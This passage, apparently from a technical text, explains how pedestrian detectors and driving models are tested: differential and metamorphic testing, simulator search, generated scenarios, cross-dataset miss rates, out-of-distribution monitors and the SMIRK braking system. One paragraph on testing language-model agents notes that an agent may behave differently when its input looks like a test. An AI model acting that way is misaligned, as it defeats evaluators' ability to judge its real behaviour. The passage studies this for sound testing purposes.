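Once engineers know what they are looking for, they can try to generate it. They need a way to produce inputs and a test oracle, the source of the correct answers. If they have several models for the same task, they can use the models to check each other. This is *differential testing*, which programmers had long used on compilers and other ordinary software. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks. Their tool works as follows:

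1. It takes an unlabelled image on which all the models agree.
2. It picks one of the models at random.
3. It calculates how to change the pixels so that this model becomes less confident in the shared answer while the others stay confident. It also tries to switch on an internal unit that no earlier test has switched on.
4. It limits the change to something that could happen to a camera, such as a darker or brighter image, a single rectangle that blocks part of the view, or small black spots that imitate dirt.
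5. It applies the change and repeats the calculation until one model gives a different answer.

In the third step, the tool tries to increase this score:

score = Σ (other models' confidence) − λ₁ × (chosen model's confidence) + λ₂ × (output of the unused unit)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. Suppose three detectors report a pedestrian with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the tool picks the first. With λ₁ at 1 and the last term left out, the score is 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.90 = 0.75. If a slightly darker image lowers the confidences to 0.40, 0.84 and 0.78, the score rises to 1.22. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first detector now misses the pedestrian.

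Pei and colleagues tested three networks that steer a car from camera images. Starting from 2,000 images, their tool found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. In one case, darkening the image slightly made a network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. The networks' mean squared error on the normal test images was below 0.001, so ordinary testing had given little indication of this problem.

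Those counts correspond to 86% to 97% of the starting images, so for most ordinary images there is a similar one on which these networks disagree. The percentages are not failure rates, because the tool searches for changes that cause disagreement, and a camera on the road may rarely encounter exactly those changes.

The method can't find a mistake that all the models make. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem because developers usually build and train their networks independently. However, their own three steering networks were variants of one Nvidia design, all trained on the same footage. If three pedestrian detectors are trained on footage without mobility scooters, all three may fail to detect them, and the method would find no disagreement.

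Models that are too similar also make the search harder. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two networks whose training sets differed by a single image. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took about 257 steps on average.

A disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. Pei and colleagues suggest taking the majority's answer as the label, but this fails if only one of three detectors has learned to recognise costumes. For steering, there may be no single right answer, since two slightly different angles can both be safe.

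### Changes that should not alter the answer

*Metamorphic testing* needs only one model. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, and checks whether the model's output shows that effect. A pedestrian detector should give the same rectangles for a slightly brighter image, and mirrored rectangles for a mirrored image. If the tester pastes a person into an empty part of the road, the detector should report one more person.

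*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used this approach on three networks that predict steering angles, taken from a public competition. The tool changed an image's brightness or contrast; shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated or blurred it; or added fog or rain. It also combined these changes, keeping the combinations that switched on new internal units. The rule was that the correct steering angle should stay nearly the same after the changes.

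"Nearly" needs a number, because small differences in steering are harmless. Tian and colleagues accepted an output if

(human driver's angle − network's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unchanged images. A larger λ tolerates larger errors. For the network called Rambo, the MSE was 0.05 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ at 5, the squared error can reach 0.25, which is 12.5 degrees. The test therefore ignores some errors that could matter on a narrow road.

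The 2018 survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* describes the method as needing no manual labels. That is true if the tester compares the two outputs directly, but the formula uses the human driver's steering angle for the original image, so it needs one label for that image, which can be reused for every altered version.

With λ at 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors. They checked these by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, but acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. Fog on the Rambo network alone accounted for 4,112 errors, so the total mostly reflects one weakness in one network. The totals for all three networks also depend strongly on the tolerance.

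| λ | Errors in fog | Errors in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

A reader who sees only "thousands of errors" therefore can't tell that fog remains a serious problem at every tolerance in the table, while most of the errors in rain are small.

Metamorphic testing is limited by its rule and by the images it starts from. Rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues left out such changes. The rule also fails if added fog is thick enough to hide a person. If the rule compares only a detector's two outputs, a detector that misses a person both before and after the change still passes. Blurring or shifting an image also cannot add new objects to it, such as a child to an empty street.

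Tian and colleagues also retrained one network with some of the foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on foggy images it had not seen, and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rainy ones. These test images were made with the same effects as the new training images, so the improvement may not carry over to snow.

### Searching a simulator

A simulator can create a scene with a child in it and detect a collision without anyone labelling an image. The tester describes the scene through parameters, such as walking speed and the position of a parked van, and a program searches for values that make the car fail.

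Suppose the situation has six parameters with ten values each, which gives a million combinations. If the car fails in 100 of them, random testing needs about 10,000 runs on average to find one failure. A search can be faster if near misses lie close to failures. It typically proceeds like this:

1. Run a few dozen random combinations and record the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian in each.
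2. Take the runs with the smallest gaps and change their parameters slightly.
3. Run the new combinations, keep those with smaller gaps, and repeat until the car hits the pedestrian or the budget runs out.
4. Start again from a different region, because the search may otherwise keep finding versions of the same failure.

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with ranges and probabilities instead of fixed values, for example a pedestrian who starts between half a metre and two metres behind a van. VerifAI is a toolkit that can draw scenes from such a program, run the system on them, and use the results to choose the next scenes. *Adaptive stress testing* adds disturbances during a run, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's change of pace. Its search gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable way the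 system can fail.

Tian and colleagues describe an early search of this kind, which Raja Ben Abdessalem and others published in 2016. It tested a system that warns drivers of pedestrians who are hard to see. The search used sensor data that other software had already processed, so it tested the warning logic but not the recognition of people in images.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns driving models that combine images and language to choose the car's actions. It simulates a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. This one situation needs many parameters, including the choice and placement of the pedestrian and the obstacle, the walking speed, the point where the pedestrian's path crosses the car's, and the time to collision when the pedestrian first becomes visible. The program works backwards from the car's arrival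 at the crossing point to calculate when the pedestrian should start walking. If the car will arrive after 10 seconds and the time to collision should be 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian has to appear at 8.5 seconds. If walking out of cover takes 2 seconds, the pedestrian sets off at 6.5 seconds.

The paper sets limits to keep the tests fair. The pedestrian must stay hidden for at least 0.7 seconds and be at least 50 pixels tall on first appearing. The braking that an expert driver would need must not exceed 8 m/s², because otherwise the search would mostly return crashes that no driver could prevent. For example, a car travelling at 40 km/h with 1 second to go is about 11 metres from the crossing point, so it has to begin braking at 8 m/s² within about 0.3 seconds to stop in that distance.

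These limits also exclude some cases an evaluator may care about. The distant pedestrian described at the beginning, at 35 pixels tall, would be too small for this test.

The paper pairs each scene with a control that has the same obstacle and approach but no pedestrian. Without the control, a car that brakes for every parked van would appear to have detected the pedestrian. The tester can count braking as a response to the pedestrian only if the car doesn't brake in the control.

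Recent driving models still fail in simulated situations they haven't seen. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested several of them on new situations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The score of one model, SimLingo, fell from 98.50 to 19.68 on part of the benchmark, where it collided in 87% of cases. In a pedestrian scenario, it slowed down but didn't correctly identify the people on the road, and hit them. When the models met something unfamiliar, they usually kept following the lane instead of stopping.

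The benchmark also shows why counting collisions is not enough. Two models predicted the wrong orientation for a parked car because they defaulted to the one seen in earlier CARLA demonstrations, but they still passed it safely. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to drive at full speed and crashed. An evaluator who counts only crashes would pass the two models with faulty perception and might blame perception for TransFuser++'s planning failure.

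A search can't find anything the simulator doesn't contain. If the simulator's library of figures has no one in a wheelchair or a costume, no choice of parameters will put such a person on the road. A search that finds no failure is also weak evidence of safety, because failures may lie in a region it didn't visit.

### Scenes from generative models

Generative models learn from examples how to produce new images, video or movements. Testers first used them as better image filters. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* describes DeepRoad, which used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) to turn ordinary road images into snowy or rainy ones. In a GAN, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. According to the survey, the results are hard to distinguish from real scenes. DeepRoad uses the same oracle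 as DeepTest, the rule that the answer should not change.

Generating movement is harder. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), another survey, reports that a GAN built to generate pedestrians crossing the road made some of them move erratically, particularly when crossing from the left. The GAN also tended to repeat similar crossings, which were realistic enough for its discriminator network to classify as real but varied less than real crossings.

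The survey also describes a lane-change generator whose scenarios were diverse but clustered in some areas and left others nearly empty, possibly because the model was biased towards rare or critical cases. Such scenarios are useful for finding failures, but not for estimating how often they will occur on the road.

Newer work often uses *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an example emerges. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained one to generate possible failures of a self-driving car from any initial traffic state. At a four-way intersection, it produced realistic and varied failures without an external training dataset or prior knowledge of the system under test. This makes it practical for manufacturers with few recorded accidents. However, the test covered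 only one type of intersection, and a failure in how cars move there need not involve a camera image.

*World models* predict how a whole scene will look after each action of the car, so the system under test can drive through generated video that responds when it brakes or steers. However, a purely generated video may have no stored list of people and their positions. The tester then has to rely on the description used to generate the scene, or find the people with another detector. The model may have left out a child that the description mentions, and the other detector may miss the same people as the one under test.

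Testers generate scenarios for language-model agents in a similar way, except that the inputs are text. For an agent that answers a company's email, one language model might write a situation and play the customer while the agent responds using simulated tools. Fixed rules or another model then judge the record. A rule can reliably detect that the agent deleted a file, much as a driving simulator detects a collision. It is harder to decide whether a reply was misleading, and a judging model may share the agent's mistakes. Testers can also reword a request without changing its meaning and check that the agent does the same thing. Realism is a problem here too, since an agent may behave differently if the text looks like a test.

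### Whether the failures are real

A generated failure is only useful if the input could occur and the expected answer is right. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automated validators and 220 human assessors. According to the automated validators, 84% of the generated inputs were valid, meaning recognisable as belonging to the task. But some valid inputs no longer matched their expected labels.

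Even when 84% of generated inputs are valid, invalid inputs can make up most of the failures. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 images, of which 840 are valid. If a detector fails on 5% of the valid images and 60% of the invalid ones, it fails on 42 valid and 96 invalid images. About 70% of the reported failures then come from images that no camera would produce. An evaluator therefore needs to know the share of valid inputs among the failures, not just among all the inputs. Riccio and Tonella's figure of 84% also comes from classification tasks, and the share may be higher or lower for generated street scenes.

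Failures found with realistic images may not recur on the road. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their fog and rain may not be exactly reproducible in reality, because real conditions also depend on the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops. Neither they nor Pei and colleagues reproduced their failures with a real car. Their results show that the networks are sensitive to certain changes, but not how often a driver would encounter them.

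Engineers can estimate how many simulated failures would also happen in reality by staging a random sample of them on a test track. If 28 of 40 recur, probably about 70% of the simulated failures in similar situations are real. Engineers should also recreate known track failures in the simulator, because it can miss real failures. Hsu's tests would be a good source, since one car never warned of a crossing pedestrian. If the simulated version of that car warns every time, its successes elsewhere in the simulator are poor evidence of how the real car would perform.

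It is also uncertain how far a generator can go beyond its training data. It can combine familiar things in new ways, such as by putting a person in a chicken costume on a wet road at night, so it is better suited to scene-level corner cases, in which familiar objects appear in unusual places, than to kinds of object absent from that data. A generator trained on the same footage as the detector is likely to miss the same kinds of object. One trained on a much wider collection of images may be able to generate mobility scooters even if the detector's footage contains none.

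The 2025 survey reports that adding data for underrepresented classes made generated samples more realistic and more diverse. This suggests a practical limit on generating very rare cases. For example, engineers may need to record some real people on mobility scooters before a generator can produce convincing variations of them, so they must first know that the data lacks mobility scooters.

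## Out-of-distribution inputs as tests and as alarms

Engineers who don't know what their training data lacks can still collect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as images from another city, and test how much worse a detector does on them. They can also add a monitor, a second program that has to recognise images unlike the training data on the road and raise an alarm.

### Changed conditions and new kinds of object

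An image can be new without being OOD. Delseny and colleagues point out that a training set is only a sample of the input space. If the training footage comes from cars that drove around Hamburg every day for a year, footage recorded there the next day is new, but it still fits the training distribution.

Inputs can fall outside the training distribution because the conditions around familiar objects change, which researchers call *covariate shift*. Snow, dusk or a different lens alters the pixels that show a person, but the correct label is still "person". *UPRE* (2025), a paper on adapting detectors to new conditions, mentions that street layouts vary between cities and that rain at night combines poor light with reflective surfaces.

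Inputs can also be out of distribution because they contain a new kind of object, such as a bear in the road when the training footage had no bears. This is called *semantic shift*.

The right response depends on the kind of shift. In snow, the detector should still find the person. When the object is a bear, the detector should report no pedestrian, and another part of the system has to make the car brake. A person on a mobility scooter falls between these cases, because the detector has never seen such an object but must still report the person on it.

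### Performing and noticing

Detecting people correctly in unusual inputs is a different task from recognizing that the inputs are unusual, which a monitor does so that it can hand control to the driver. In light snow, the detector may find everyone while the monitor raises an alarm, causing a needless handover. More dangerously, the detector may miss a person while the monitor raises no alarm. A single figure for "OOD performance" may not distinguish these cases.

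Detecting an out-of-distribution (OOD) input helps only if there is time to act. At 40 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 22 metres in that time. Even a perfect OOD monitor would also not catch mistakes in familiar scenes, such as failing to detect a child between parked cars.

### Tests on other cities and cameras

In *cross-dataset evaluation*, researchers train a detector on one collection of images and test whether it still performs on another. A random split of a single collection can't replace this, because almost identical frames from the same drive end up in both the training and test sets. Holding back whole cities, cameras or seasons for testing avoids this overlap.

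Testers usually score pedestrian detectors by their *log-average miss rate*. A lower confidence threshold makes a detector miss fewer people but report more that aren't there, so the tester measures the share of people missed at nine settings, from one false report per 100 images up to one per image. The score is the geometric mean of these nine rates. With three settings instead of nine, miss rates of 20%, 10% and 5% would give a score of 10%. Even the strictest setting is lenient for a car, since one false report per 100 images means 18 a minute at 30 images a second.

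According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), researchers most often report this score for a "reasonable" subset, in which people are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. This subset excludes the distant person of 35 pixels and most of the difficult cases near parked cars. On CityPersons, a set of street scenes, the CSP detector has a miss rate of 11.0% on the reasonable subset and 49.3% on people who are less than 65% visible.

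In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained and tested detectors on two well-known datasets. Caltech comes from ten hours of video recorded in Los Angeles, and CityPersons comes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table shows some of the miss rates on the reasonable subset, in per cent.

| Detector | Caltech, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
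|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRCNN, adapted to pedestrians | 8.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
| FRCNN, not adapted | 12.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

Comparisons are only fair between results on the same test images. On Caltech's images of Los Angeles, CSP missed 5.0% of pedestrians after training on Caltech and 12.1% after training on CityPersons, so the change of training data more than doubled the miss rate. Comparing that 12.1% with the 11.0% that the CityPersons-trained model missed on CityPersons would understate the effect, because Caltech is the easier test.

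The ranking of the detectors also changed. CSP and BGCNet are designed for pedestrians, while Cascade R-CNN is a general object detector. Cascade R-CNN was slightly worse than both when trained and tested on the same dataset, but better than both when tested on a different one. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the specialised designs fit the popular datasets too closely. The results for the two versions of FRCNN only partly support this, because adapting it to pedestrians made it worse when trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, but better when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons.

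The very high miss rates in the last column reflect more than the move from Los Angeles to Germany. The detectors trained on Caltech also had much less variety to learn from, since Caltech's training images show 1,273 different people and those of CityPersons show 19,238.

A detector can do well on a dataset it wasn't trained on if its training images are varied enough. Cascade R-CNN missed 3.4% of the people in the Caltech dataset after training on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes from the web, compared with 6.2% after training on Caltech itself. After training on two other large collections in sequence, it missed 2.5%. Four years later, *Robust Pedestrian Detection via Constructing Versatile Pedestrian Knowledge Bank* (2024) reported 2.7% for a newer detector whose training included Caltech. Training on CityPersons itself was harder to match, and Cascade R-CNN missed 15.1% of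 the people in that dataset after training on CrowdHuman.

Image collections that look alike can still differ enough to raise a detector's miss rate. EuroCity Persons covers 31 European cities, and its images closely resemble those of CityPersons. Hasan and colleagues tested Cascade R-CNN on the daytime images of EuroCity Persons. The miss rate was 6.9% after training on EuroCity Persons and 17.4% after training on CityPersons. For people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the miss rates were 12.6% and 40.5%.

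Newer designs have not removed the problem. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) found in *Pedestrian Detection* that a transformer, a network design that had overtaken older ones on many image tasks, struggled more than convolutional networks when the shift was large. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) tested general object detectors and found that performance fell sharply, even though it counted only the kinds of object that both datasets label. Datasets follow different rules about what to mark and where a rectangle should end, so part of the drop may come from detectors losing points for following the rules they learned.

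A large dataset isn't necessarily varied either. *Descriptor* (2026) introduces a dataset of infrared and colour images for finding people. In its tests, models trained on LLVIP did poorly on other datasets, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them. These two 2026 papers report average precision, so their figures can't go in the table of miss rates.

A cross-dataset test changes the city, the camera and the labelling rules at once. To study one factor, researchers have to hold the others constant. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) does this for darkness by training two detectors on the daytime images of EuroCity Persons. It compares them with versions further trained on either artificial night images plus some real ones or the full set of real night images. The version further trained on all the real images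 shows how much of the performance lost at night more training can recover.

For models trained on very large collections, it can be hard to tell whether a test is OOD. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, reached an average precision of 34.3% on street scenes with artificial fog, without any training on that dataset. But its original training images may have included foggy streets. To claim that a model copes with new conditions, an evaluator needs access to its training data, or at least a way to search it.

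### How a monitor scores an input

A monitor reduces each input to a number and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. Most methods use a network that sorts images into classes, and many take the number from its raw scores. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores for the classes, the *softmax* function turns them into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

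The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest class confidence is low. This can fail because the confidences must add up to 1 even when none of the classes fits. A network with only the classes "pedestrian", "car" and "background" may label a bear "pedestrian" with 97% confidence.

ODIN, a 2017 method, changes this score in two ways. It divides the raw scores by a large constant, such as 1,000, which makes the confidences much more even. It also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top confidence. This shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. Calculating it takes extra time for each image, which matters in a moving car.

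The *energy* score uses information that softmax discards:

energy = −ln Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with two classes gives one image raw scores of 2 and 0, and another image 12 and 10. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the top confidence is 88% for both images, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1. Familiar images tend to have large raw scores and so a low energy, which suggests that the first image is less familiar.

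Other monitors look at the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates before the class scores. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features lie from the average for the nearest class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features, μ is the class average, and Σ is a table of how the features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features typically vary by 10 and by 1 across training images of pedestrians. An image that is 10 away from the average on only the first feature has a distance of 1, and an image that is 5 away on only the second has a distance of 5. The second image is more unusual, although its ordinary distance from the average is smaller.

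A more direct approach is to train a *density model*, which learns how probable each possible image is under the training distribution, so a monitor could flag the improbable ones. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and others showed that this can fail badly. Their density models, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs.

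A biased coin shows how this is possible. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, which is about 10^70 times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet nobody will ever see it, because there are so many sequences with about 600 heads. In the same way, an image can have a high density without resembling anything the training process would produce. House-number pictures are smoother and less varied than photographs of animals, which may be why the models assigned them such high densities.

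Researchers still use most of these scores as baselines. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 others, including softmax confidence, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and energy.

A pedestrian detector draws a rectangle around each person it finds and scores each rectangle separately. If it draws no rectangle around a child, a monitor that examines only rectangles can't flag the error. Finding missed people requires a monitor that examines the whole image or uses another sensor.

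### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a monitor's score separates normal inputs from OOD ones. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the score separates the two groups completely. At 84%, the monitor ranks about one in six such pairs in the wrong order.

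FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the monitor correctly identifies 95% of the target group. If the target group is the OOD inputs, FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags when it flags 95% of the OOD ones. Many papers treat normal inputs as the target group instead, which makes FPR95 the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. An FPR95 of 60% can mean either that the monitor flags 60% of normal inputs or that it accepts 60% of OOD inputs, so evaluators have to check which definition a paper uses.

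### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is OOD, and a monitor flags 95% of OOD frames and 5% of normal ones. On average, 10,000 frames produce 0.95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 527 is correct.

At 30 frames a second, a car processes 108,000 frames an hour, and the monitor raises about 5,400 false alarms and about 10 real ones. A driver would soon ignore the alarms, and a car that braked at every one would be unusable.

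For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 10,500 normal frames. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms to 13 or 14 an hour if they occurred independently. But successive frames are nearly the same, so a harmless oddity, such as an unusual poster, will probably trigger the monitor in all three.

### What benchmark results cover

In a typical benchmark, researchers treat one dataset as normal and others as OOD. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides the OOD datasets into *near-OOD* sets, which have similar content but new classes, and *far-OOD* sets, which differ greatly from the normal data, according to the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025). If the normal data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because it contains photographs of other things, and MNIST is far-OOD because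 it contains handwritten digits.

Even a recent method performs very differently on near and far out-of-distribution inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text, and compares each image with descriptions of things the image should not show. The table gives some of its results on OpenOOD.

| Normal images | OOD images | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
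| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 37.26 | 91.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 60.10 | 84.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (far) | 0.01 | 99.97 |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO (near) | 60.90 | 84.16 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures (far) | 18.17 | 96.74 |

The paper reports that its method has the highest AUROC of those compared on the near-OOD sets of the smaller benchmarks, so these results come from a competitive method. The method separates handwritten digits from photographs almost perfectly, but that is of little use on a road, where a mobility scooter among bicycles and wheelchairs is closer to the near-OOD case.

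Swapping which of the two CIFAR datasets is in-distribution and which is OOD changes the FPR95 from about 37% to 60%, although the images are the same. The result therefore applies only to a specific pairing of in-distribution and OOD datasets, and a monitor has no single detection rate for "OOD inputs".

Detector rankings also depend on the chosen sets. In *RankOOD* (2025), G-ODIN, a successor to ODIN, came first on far-OOD images when CIFAR-100 was the normal set, but last on near-OOD images for every normal set in the comparison. A manufacturer that picked its monitor from the far-OOD ranking might have picked the worst one for objects that resemble pedestrians.

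These results can't establish that a monitor will detect unknown inputs, because people chose the OOD sets. Developers also see the scores and keep the methods that do well, so the methods can become tailored to those sets, much as training alterations can come to resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C. An independent team can reduce this problem by collecting OOD images that the developers never see. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of object that the team thought of or found by chance.

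### Whether detection can be learned

There is a mathematical limit to how well better methods can solve this. Zhen Fang and others asked in 2022 when OOD detection is *learnable*, meaning that a method with enough normal training data gets as close as desired to the best available rule in every case in a stated family. Each case consists of the normal inputs and the OOD inputs that will turn up later.

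They proved that no method can succeed if the family includes every possible case, because different cases can produce exactly the same training data. Suppose half of the normal images show daylight and half show dusk, and half of all inputs in operation are OOD. In one case, the OOD images look like neither daylight nor dusk, so the best rule accepts all dusk images and makes no errors. In another case, every OOD image is indistinguishable from a normal dusk image. Accepting dusk images then misclassifies 50% of all inputs, while rejecting them misclassifies 25%.

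A method trained only on normal images can't distinguish the two cases, however many images it has, because the normal images are the same in both. Its error rate may be 25 percentage points above the best possible in one case if it learns to accept dusk images, and in the other if it learns to reject them.

That example requires OOD inputs that look like normal ones. Fang and others also proved that detection can be impossible even when the two don't overlap, if the input space is infinite and the model can draw only boundaries of limited complexity. The OOD inputs might lie just outside the normal ones, or in a gap between them, and no training example shows where the boundary should go.

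If normal and OOD inputs don't overlap and the input space is finite, a flexible enough network can learn to detect OOD inputs, because enough training data will include practically every normal input and the network can learn to reject everything else. This result applies to camera images in principle, since the number of possible images is finite. But that number has about 15 million digits, so the result is useless in practice.

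Researchers have since argued that the negative results are too pessimistic for practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) shows that some of the conditions behind those results may not hold in practical situations, and gives exact conditions under which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learning to let the amount of data needed vary from case to case, which turns several of the negative results into positive ones.

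The reply works for restricted domains. If engineers know that every foreign object on a factory road will differ clearly from a person, a monitor can learn to tell them apart. But that knowledge is a claim about the unknown inputs, and it can't come from the training images. Relaxing the definition has a similar problem. Even if some amount of data is guaranteed to be enough, a manufacturer can't know when to stop collecting it if that amount depends on OOD inputs that nobody has seen.

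### A monitor in a pedestrian-braking system

SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian-braking system that runs only in a simulator, shows how a monitor behaves in a very restricted domain. Its developers, Markus Borg and others, published the complete safety case. They limited the system to a straight rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the system works in four steps:

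1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A detector, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If the detector reports one, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. If it does, and the detection also passes some simple checks, such as that pedestrians don't fly, the car brakes.

The monitor is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it learned only from training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image is above 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection.

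The developers first gave the monitor the whole image. This looked promising for changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but not for unfamiliar objects, because an object on the road takes up too little of the image. They then gave it only the area inside the detector's rectangle, which worked better for objects. A system that must detect both kinds of shift may therefore need two monitors. The developers also had to switch the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

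The tests used eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. The training data contained a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual clothes and some cylinders. An independent team then tested the system on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training.

| Result on the independent test images | Without monitor | With monitor | Limit |
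|---|---|---|---|
| False reports per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |

The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids, although the developers had chosen its threshold using cylinders. This is some evidence that it works on new objects, at least when they are plain shapes from the same simulator. Without the monitor, the system would have exceeded its limit for false reports.

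But the monitor also rejected people. It can only cancel detections, not add them, so each real person it wrongly rejects becomes a missed pedestrian. Within 50 metres, the number of missed pedestrians rose from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 13 were of the woman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker, the only man in those images.

The safety case concludes that the system met all its requirements, which is true on average. It identifies children as the most troublesome group, but the system missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. It missed the construction worker much more often. Each figure walked through the same scenes, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,592 images within that distance. This puts his miss rate at about 8%, above the 7% allowed for pedestrians as a whole.

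SMIRK's operational design domain explicitly includes construction workers, but its training data didn't. The monitor compares images with the training data and has no access to the written domain. Adding construction workers to the training data would probably fix this failure, but not the same failure for other people in unfamiliar clothes.

The system tests did not reveal the problem. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated approaches to a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. Only four runs used the construction worker, and the car stopped in time in all four. Four runs are too few to rule out a serious weakness, particularly because SMIRK keeps treating an object as foreign once the monitor has rejected it. A single rejected frame can therefore cancel braking for the rest of the approach.

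The developers made the monitor cancel braking because false braking might cause a rear-end collision, whereas a driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper about SMIRK, makes this argument. The argument depends on an attentive driver, and the operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone. In a car without a driver, an unfamiliar object on a collision course is a reason to slow down, whether or not it is a person.

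## Measuring how much of an open input space has been tested

Comparing SMIRK's training data item by item with its written operational design domain (ODD) would have shown, before the first test, that construction workers were missing from the data. Such comparisons measure *coverage*, the share of a stated set of conditions, combinations or internal states that the tests have exercised.

Engineers cannot calculate what share of all possible street scenes they have tested, because they cannot list every scene. Each coverage measure therefore counts something they can list, such as ranges of operating conditions, combinations of settings, or units inside the network, so anything missing from the list does not affect the score.

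### Completeness and representativeness

In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers of learned systems to define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and to show that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

A test set is complete if it includes examples from every part of the domain, and representative if each kind of scene appears as often as it does in operation. These aims conflict when a condition is rare. If a child in the rain at night makes up one in 5,000 encounters, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about two such images, which is too few to test that condition. Adding 500 more makes the set more complete but less representative. The overall miss rate no longer estimates the rate on the road unless the evaluator reweights the results.

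EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each box. Developers choose how small the boxes are. EASA concedes in its concept paper that parameters such as brightness may describe images too shallowly, and that nobody can codify every possible background.

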